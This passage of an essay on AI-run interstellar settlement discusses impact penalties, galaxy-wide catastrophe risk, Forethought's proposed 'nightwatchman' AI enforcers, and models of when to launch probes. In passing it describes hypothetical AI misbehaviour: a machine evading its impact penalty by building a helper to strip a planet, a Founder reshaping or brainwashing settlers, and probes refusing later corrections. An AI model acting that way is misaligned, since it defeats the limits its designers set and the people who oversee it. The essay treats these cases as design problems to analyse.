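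The method suits a household robot better than a Founder, whose job is to have an enormous effect. It also works badly once people depend on the machine. If the machine did nothing, the air supply would fail, so keeping the air on counts as a large effect and incurs a penalty. The designers could instead measure changes from the machine's arrival, but then the settlers' presence would count as a change. The machine could also avoid the penalty by building a helper and letting it strip the planet, because the penalty tracks only the machine's own abilities, which would barely change.

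### Many colonies, one catastrophe

These limits don't apply to the settlers' descendants, who might do things that the machine never would. Jordan Stone argued in 2025 that this makes interstellar settlement extremely dangerous, because some disasters could spread across a galaxy. His examples include hostile self-replicating machines, strange matter that converts ordinary matter on contact, and vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered physics expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Physicists don't know whether the last two are possible.

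Settling many stars protects a civilisation from asteroids and local wars, but it also creates more groups that could start one of these disasters. If each of 100 billion settled systems has a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so in any century, the chance that at least one does is about 10% per century. The chance rises to 63% over 1,000 years and exceeds 99.99% over 10,000. Stone concludes that a governing system able to prevent this may have to be in place before the first interstellar mission leaves.

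In February 2026 he added that the danger arises only if groups are powerful, numerous and different from one another, so removing any one of these conditions would help. People could limit the resources each group controls, send the same AI to every star, or stay in virtual worlds while machines gather resources from space.

The calculation assumes that physics allows such disasters. If it doesn't, the number of colonies makes no difference. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay deliberately. Stone had given a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible at all. The calculation also assumes that the risk per century stays fairly high. If it halved every century in the example, the total risk over all time would be only about 18%. Stone considers moral agreement one of the best reasons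 to be less alarmed, since advanced civilisations that reached similar values would be unlikely to gamble with everyone's survival. His estimate of the chance that such risks are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation ranges from 20% to 70%, depending on the day.

### An enforcer on every probe

To counter this danger, Forethought proposes sending a superintelligent AI enforcer with every probe. Its essay takes the idea from *AI 2040*, a scenario by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's main proposal is to delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement on space governance briefly mentions that every colonising probe might have to carry a "nightwatchman" AI to stop its colony from seizing other people's resources. Forethought notes that others had the idea earlier, including Avi Parrack in a forum comment.

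The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which protects people's rights and does little else. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* applies the same concept on Earth, where it could be the central part of a treaty between the United States and China.

Forethought argues that punishment comes too late over interstellar distances. If somebody conquered an occupied galaxy, the neighbouring galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years, and might then prefer not to intervene. So an enforcer has to be in place beforehand. It would enforce a short code against violating property rights, destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering. The settlers would govern themselves in everything else.

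The nightwatchman would have to remain strong enough to defeat anyone in its colony. It would therefore monitor heavy industry and make sure that any new superintelligence was either on its side or unable to interfere. Every departing probe would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman and follow rules against wasteful races for territory. The nightwatchman might also enforce contracts between distant star systems and collect taxes for public goods. Legitimate authorities could send it updates, for instance after a vote for a new prohibition or the discovery of a new way to destroy the universe.

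This handles inheritance better than any of the other limits, because it doesn't rely on each successor to restrain itself. If the nightwatchman worked, a colony that built a machine without Ellery's counter couldn't launch it. Slow probes that can't replicate might not need a nightwatchman, but Forethought says nobody yet knows exactly which probes do. It warns against sending nightwatchmen later, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower them.

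Forethought asks for "100% reliability", meaning that the expected number of failures across all civilisations and the whole future should be far below one. If a billion galaxies each had a million settled systems, with one nightwatchman per system, keeping the expected number at 0.01 would require each nightwatchman's chance of failure to be one in 10¹⁷. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software could achieve this, though none of these can show that the code itself is right.

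Forethought describes the plan as a lock-in event, after which people might not be able to change the rules. A code that was too broad or too hard to update could block moral progress, while rogue groups could get round or rewrite one that was too narrow or too easy to update. Forethought therefore wants people to reflect carefully before adopting a final version, and says it is glad that no past government could fix its laws for ever.

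A flaw shared by every nightwatchman could also endanger every colony at once. Using several designs reduces that risk but makes it more likely that at least one design is flawed. If each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, using a single design gives a 1% chance that every colony has a flawed nightwatchman. With ten designs, that chance is negligible, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to about 9.6%. A single design would be safer if one rogue colony could destroy the universe, while ten would be safer if flawed nightwatchmen would only oppress their own colonies.

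The third drawback is surveillance, which might have to cover every large industrial facility in every star system. Some people would consider a future under such surveillance less valuable, even if the nightwatchmen rarely intervened. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had separated the galaxies for good, since a disaster in one could no longer reach the others. It concedes that this would leave nobody to prevent mass suffering within each galaxy. It would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code, which nobody can give for today's AI systems.

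Even a perfect nightwatchman would not solve the example mission's original problem. The Founder could redesign its residents into a million small, placid people without taking anyone's property or destroying the universe, and the residents might not suffer at all.

### Whether it is easier to forbid than to aim

The case for prohibitions is strongest for physical acts, such as launching probes above a certain mass and speed, because instruments can measure whether a limit has been crossed. Designers can also leave a wide safety margin. If they don't know how much energy it takes to trigger vacuum decay, they can forbid anything above a thousandth of the lowest estimate and lose little. They can't add a similar margin to a goal like the right number of settlers, because both too many and too few could be bad.

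People also seem to agree more about the worst outcomes than about the best. A hedonist and someone who values friendship and knowledge for their own sake would design very different settlements, but both would condemn one full of people in constant agony.

A prohibition needs a rule for risk. A machine that must never do anything that might kill a settler can't open an airlock, because any airlock might fail. If designers allow small risks, they have to decide how small, and how to add them up over millions of airlocks. They also have to decide whether the prohibition covers failing to act, since a machine could let a colony starve by doing nothing.

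The rules that matter most to settlers govern how others treat them, and these rules depend on the same concepts as the system's goal. *AI 2040* includes bans on torture and slavery, but its space governance supplement acknowledges that a superintelligent AI might have to think hard to define them exactly. The AI would have to determine what makes an experience bad, and whether a painful experience is acceptable if a very good life requires it. One reader asked why an AI able to settle such questions shouldn't also solve the rest of moral philosophy before anyone agreed on rules for space. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that people should probably hand most of these questions to AIs by then, but agreed that making AIs good enough at philosophy might be very difficult.

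Another participant in the discussion thought a ban on brainwashing would be harder to define than one on torture or slavery. A Founder would need that definition as soon as its first children could understand speech, because it would have to teach them something and no other adults would be there to notice if it went too far.

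## When to launch: the case for waiting and what waiting costs

If designers can't define a thriving settlement or rely on a list of prohibitions, they could keep the probe at home until they know more. They can still launch a delayed probe later, but they can't count on recalling one that has left. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Whether that benefit outweighs what is lost by delay depends partly on how fast the opportunity shrinks, which cosmologists can calculate. It also depends on how fast people's understanding of the goal improves, which nobody has measured.

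### What a year's delay loses

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so every year some galaxies become permanently unreachable. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal leaving Earth today could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light-years, a region of about 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light-year a year, which removes roughly three galaxies annually, or one part in 5 billion of the total.

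| Launch delayed by | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only the 55 in the Milky Way's own group |

The percentages are similar for any travel speed above 2% of light speed, but faster probes can reach far more matter. Probes that average a tenth of light speed can reach a thousandth as much matter as light can. Raising their speed from 10% to 11% of light speed would increase the volume within reach by a third, enough to make up for a delay of a billion years.

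These figures are based on the assumption that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord says that measurements fit this assumption to within about 10% but don't rule out the alternatives. If the expansion stopped accelerating, the number of reachable galaxies would have no limit. If it accelerated faster than expected, it could eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart, and a civilisation that waited might run out of time.

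The example mission's target will stay within reach because gravity holds the Milky Way together, but delay would shorten the time people could live there. If the star could support people for another 5 billion years, a year's delay would again lose one part in 5 billion of that time.

Even a tiny fraction of the universe is huge in absolute terms. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around the Milky Way, has 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in colonizing the supercluster would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. With simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

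Bostrom nevertheless concludes that people who want to maximise the number of good lives should care about safety far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting the risk of never settling them by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. According to the reference entry *astronomical waste*, writers often use the phrase for losses from failed or flawed expansion, although Bostrom coined it for losses from delay.

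Bostrom's conclusion depends on counting lives that would otherwise never exist. People who think morality concerns only those who exist or will exist anyway wouldn't count the absence of those trillions of lives as a loss. They might still want to hurry, because people alive today could die before the technology that would let them benefit arrives. He accepts that people with this view would have to balance speed against safety.

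### How long to wait

By Ord's reckoning, a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the probes' speed, the chance of success or the quality of what people build by just one part in 5 billion. A simple model shows how long designers should keep waiting. Suppose that a correct specification is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Today's specification is wrong with probability $p_0$, further study reduces that probability at a yearly rate $k$, and waiting loses a fraction $h$ of the opportunity each year. Launching after $t$ years is then worth

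$$V(t) = e^{-ht}\left(1 - p_0\,e^{-kt}\right),$$

which is highest at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{p_0\,(k+h)}{h}.$$

If this is negative, the designers should launch at once. Suppose $p_0$ is 50% and $k$ is 1% a year, so the chance of error halves about every 70 years. If the only loss from waiting is the galaxies that pass out of reach, the best wait is about 1,700 years. By then, the chance of a wrong specification is one in 50 million, and only one galaxy in 3 million has been lost.

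But waiting carries other risks. Civilisation could collapse before it launches anything, or a rival with worse goals could launch first. The model can include these dangers in $h$.

| Yearly loss from waiting, $h$ | Best wait | Chance that the specification is wrong at launch | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part in 5 billion | 1,700 years | 1 in 50 million | Almost 1 |
| 0.01% | 392 years | 1% | 0.95 |
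| 0.1% | 170 years | 9% | 0.77 |
| 1% | None | 50% | 0.5 |

Of the values of $h$, only one part in 5 billion comes from physics. The others are guesses, as are $p_0$ and $k$, and these guesses determine whether it is better to wait 17 centuries or launch at once. A discount rate has the same effect as $h$, so designers who discount the future by 1% a year should launch immediately even if nothing threatens them.

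The model also assumes that study will eventually uncover every mistake. Suppose instead that 10 of the 50 percentage points come from errors that study would never reveal. With $h$ at 0.1%, the best wait falls only slightly, to 159 years, but the chance of a correct specification can never exceed 90%.

### Leaving later and arriving first

A delay may even bring the arrival forward. In A. E. van Vogt's story "Far Centaurus" (1944), travellers reach Alpha Centauri after 500 years and find it full of people who left later in faster ships. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, asked when to leave so that no later ship would get there first. If a trip would take $\tau_0$ years with today's technology and speeds double every $d$ years, then someone who waits $t$ years arrives after

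$$t + \tau_0\,2^{-t/d}$$

years in all. At first, each year of waiting takes more than a year off the journey. Later it takes off less, and the best time to leave is at the turning point.

Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, considers a 100-year journey, the same length as the example mission's, and assumes that speeds double every 15 years. A probe that leaves now arrives in year 100, and one that leaves in year 15 arrives in year 65. The earliest possible arrival is in year 55, by a probe that leaves in year 33. Speeds can't keep doubling as they approach the speed of light, but correcting for this changes the answer very little. For a star 10 light-years away, it is best to leave once probes can travel at about 40% of light speed.

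On these assumptions, the designers could spend another three decades on the specification and the system would still arrive 45 years sooner. But once a trip takes less than about 22 years, further waiting delays the arrival.

The 15-year doubling time is doubtful. Heller gets it by drawing a line from the roughly 1 metre a second of an 1804 steam locomotive to Voyager 1's 17 kilometres a second in 2015. Readers of Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) objected that horses and sailing ships were faster than the first trains, and that Voyager belongs in the 1970s, when it was launched. One of them wrote that nothing had supported the trend for 40 years. Kennedy assumed growth of only 1.4% a year. He says, as quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), that a traveller to a star 6 light-years away should leave in about 635 years, when the trip would take 145 years. At that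 growth rate, waiting the optimal 24 years before a 100-year journey brings the arrival forward by only four years.

If a newer probe overtakes an older one, the older probe's goals also become harder to specify. Both would have orders to build a settlement at the same star, but the older probe would arrive decades later, and the newer one might have a different goal. The designers would need to tell the older probe to give way, and it would have to recognise the newer one as legitimate.

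### Launching everything in one day

The example mission is a single probe, but a civilisation could send probes almost everywhere at once. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, machines would first turn Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors. The swarm would power electromagnetic launchers that fire probes directly at distant galaxies. The part of each probe that copies itself would weigh 30 grams, a figure they base on nature, where a one-gram acorn can grow into a large solar-powered structure. Most of the rest of the probe would be fuel for slowing down.

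| Engine for slowing down | Speed | Launch mass of each probe | Bright galaxies within reach | Launch time using the swarm's full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Dust is the main danger on the way, so the plan sends two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest. On arrival, the machines build another swarm and launch probes toward nearly every star in that galaxy.

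The launch times are short mainly because the probes are light. If the self-copying part weighed 500 tonnes, as in a conservative design from 1980, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and engine efficiency the weakest. If large dust particles were ten times as common, reaching anything beyond the Milky Way's group of galaxies would be difficult.

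Launching directly at every galaxy requires few generations of copying, which gives the goal fewer chances to drift. But about 1.5 billion fusion probes would leave with the same specification before anyone had seen a settlement built from it. Even if designers noticed an error soon after launch, they would have to rely on every probe accepting a radio correction.

A trial would lose very little by comparison. The designers could send one probe to the star 10 light-years away, let it build a settlement, and wait 300 years to see how the people there fared. By Ord's figures, that delay would forfeit about one part in 17 million of the reachable galaxies. The designers would have to leave out the second half of the example mission's orders, because a trial that sent out more probes would already be an expansion.

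### Mistakes that early settlers would spread

The moral case for waiting is that today's designers, like people in earlier centuries, have probably made moral mistakes they haven't noticed. If they launch now, their machines could reproduce those mistakes around billions of stars, where nobody could undo them. Toby Ord, William MacAskill and others have therefore proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, once reasonably safe, works out what it values before doing anything irreversible. Some supporters would have very capable AI systems do much of the philosophy. Others would accept a delay of a million years, which would put only 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

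In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that values could stop changing as societies develop, which would weaken the common reply that a bad start need not last. New generations have changed their societies' values partly because parents could not determine what their children believed. Technology could let people design both their AI systems and their children to share their views. This is close to what a Founder would do when it raised the first settlers.

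Conquest has also repeatedly changed who controls territory, at great human cost, and settling space could end that too. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds it first may be able to keep it indefinitely. Trade might change who owns what a little, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the first one. MacAskill describes several ways to allocate star systems initially. Under "finders keepers", the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would hold almost everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Even a careful procedure could go wrong if the principle behind it was mistaken.

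The argument assumes that defending a star system is easier than attacking one, which has never been tested. If attacking were easier, early mistakes would be easier to reverse, but settlers would live under a constant threat of war, so neither case is a good reason to hurry.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends delaying large-scale settlement. A new space law or treaty could require international agreement for any travel beyond the solar system, or allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. Such a clause might be easy to add now, because governments think rapid expansion into space is very unlikely in the next few decades. A survey probe could still leave, but the example mission would need permission. Inspectors would have to check that the probe couldn't also build a settlement, which might be hard if it could copy itself.

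### If a rival launches first

A group that waits can lose its chance if another launches first. Armstrong and Sandberg expect a large civilisation to contain people who want to fill the universe with value, and others who want to escape its rulers. As energy became cheaper, small groups could launch probes on their own. A government that wanted to prevent this might send "police probes" everywhere first, even if it had no use for the territory. Two civilisations could also race to claim the universe because neither trusted the other, even if both were content to leave it empty.

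In the model of waiting, rivals raise $h$. Ten groups that each have a 0.1% chance of launching each year produce a combined risk of about 1% a year, which is enough to make an immediate launch the best choice. If every group does this calculation, each launches at once with a specification it considers as likely to be wrong as right, even though they would all do better by agreeing to wait.

The case for an immediate launch also assumes that a rival's victory would be worth nothing. If the rival's goal were half as good as one's own, the loss would be half as large. A faster probe can also overcome a head start when the target is distant. A rival travelling to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, at 80% of light speed would take more than 3.1 million years. A group that waited 500,000 years and then travelled at 99% of light speed would arrive first. But during the wait, the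 rival could have settled most of the Milky Way and prevented anyone else from launching.

An agreement to wait would be hard to enforce after a launch began, since the launch might take only hours. Forethought discusses a similar problem with slowing down AI, where each country gains by going fast if the other goes slow. Countries cooperate more easily when they face the same choice repeatedly and can see what the others are doing. If one country launched all its probes at once, the others would have no second round in which to retaliate. But the industry needed for that launch would take decades to build and would be easier to see, so countries could agree to restrict very large solar collectors and launchers instead of waiting to restrict the probes themselves.

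That would stop a mass launch, but it might not stop a single self-copying probe, whose descendants could build the rest of the probes at another star. Shulman's plan to send probes first and their instructions later would also ease the pressure to race, but it relies on the probes following those instructions.

### If the waiting itself goes wrong

A ban on launches would need an authority able to enforce it for centuries, and that authority could become the danger the ban was meant to prevent. Forethought describes how temporary power could become permanent. Leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, and then for another 40. If each period is twice as long as the last, they have ruled for 1,270 years after seven periods. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The rulers of a long reflection would have an especially good excuse to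 stay, because they could say that the reflection wasn't finished.

The benefit of waiting also depends on people learning. If the authority suppressed dissent, or if each generation designed its children to agree with it, $k$ in the model would fall to zero and further waiting would achieve nothing. People might grow more confident in their values only because nobody questioned them.

One safeguard would be to make the ban temporary. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a successful precedent. Its members began with interim agreements and opened negotiations on permanent ones five years later. This arrangement helped persuade countries other than the United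 States to join.

But a ban that needs regular renewal can lapse too soon. If people voted every 20 years and each vote had a 2% chance of ending the ban by mistake, there would be a 64% chance of this happening within 1,000 years. Designers would have to weigh this risk against the risk of giving one body permanent control.

Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to disasters on Earth. Settlements elsewhere in the solar system would protect against many of these, and messages would reach them within hours, so people could still correct them. A nearby supernova could still threaten them all. Forethought also worries that a country or company that seized the solar system's unclaimed resources could turn a brief technological lead into permanent dominance. Even settlement within the solar system would therefore need rules.

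### Flawed settlers or empty galaxies

Some people would rather have a flawed civilisation in a distant galaxy than none. They think that if the ancient Greeks could have sent a self-copying probe to a galaxy about to pass out of reach, launching it would have been better than leaving the galaxy empty, even though it would have spread slavery along with Greek philosophy and theatre.

Whether they are right depends on how bad the flaws are. The earlier model treated a wrong specification as worth nothing, which made the best wait 170 years with $h$ at 0.1%. If a flawed settlement is worth half as much as a good one, the best wait falls to about 100 years, and at nine-tenths as much, the designers should launch immediately. If a flawed settlement does as much harm as a good one does good, they should wait 240 years. An enslaved population spread across a galaxy could plausibly be that bad.

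The example also applies only to galaxies that people must settle now or never, and only about three of those pass out of reach each year. A launch 2,400 years ago aimed only at such galaxies would have affected about 7,000, while a launch at every reachable galaxy would have put Greek values in 20 billion. The argument therefore supports sending early probes only to galaxies at the edge of reach. Those probes would arrive so late that no report could come back, but for the same reason their mistakes could not spread to other galaxies.

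An abandoned galaxy would not necessarily stay empty either. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates about a 50% chance that alien civilisations would eventually settle humanity's part of the cosmos if life on Earth died out. If only humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. The alternative to settlement by flawed humans may therefore be settlement by others whose values nobody can predict.

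### Probes slow enough to overtake

Designers could try to get the benefits of both plans by launching now at less than full speed. If they later improved the specification, they could send faster probes to overtake the old ones. At half the speed of light, a probe would take 5 million years to reach Andromeda. A successor travelling at 99% could leave almost 2.5 million years later and still get there first. The example mission allows much less time. If its probe travels at 10% of light speed and a later one at 40%, the later one has to leave by year 75.

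The obvious objection is that the slow probes would then serve no purpose. Anyone able to send faster probes would do so, even if they carried the same instructions as the slow ones, because reaching a galaxy sooner is worth far more than the resources needed for an extra probe. The designers might as well wait and send only the fast probes.

This holds if the civilisation survives to launch them. If it collapses during the long reflection, the slow probes still arrive, so they act as insurance. But they would be carrying the unfinished specification, with nobody left to correct it. An insurance probe should therefore have modest orders, such as preserving a library and a small settlement, and no permission to send out more probes.

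A faster probe that arrives first must still persuade the slower one to give up its old goal or be able to stop it by force. If the slower probe would accept a correction, a radio message could deliver it sooner than any probe. Otherwise, the designers would be sending the faster probe to fight it.

### Places to leave alone

All these calculations treat an unsettled galaxy as a loss. People who would rather keep most of the universe as a nature preserve, or who expect settlement to bring more suffering than happiness, disagree. For them, a galaxy that passes out of reach is permanently safe from human interference. On that view, delay does no harm in those galaxies, and the designers don't need to estimate $k$ to justify it.

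Ord suggests that the facts could also change people's aims. A civilisation that meant to bring life to a barren universe might turn to exploration and stewardship if it found simple life everywhere. That change of mind would be much less useful after settlement, because people can settle an untouched planet later but can't restore the life that a settlement has destroyed.

The example mission's machine finds microbes only in year 130, when children are already growing up there. If the designers had spent another 50 years before launch building telescopes that could detect such life from Earth, they could have chosen a different star. The delay would have lost about one part in 100 million of the reachable galaxies.
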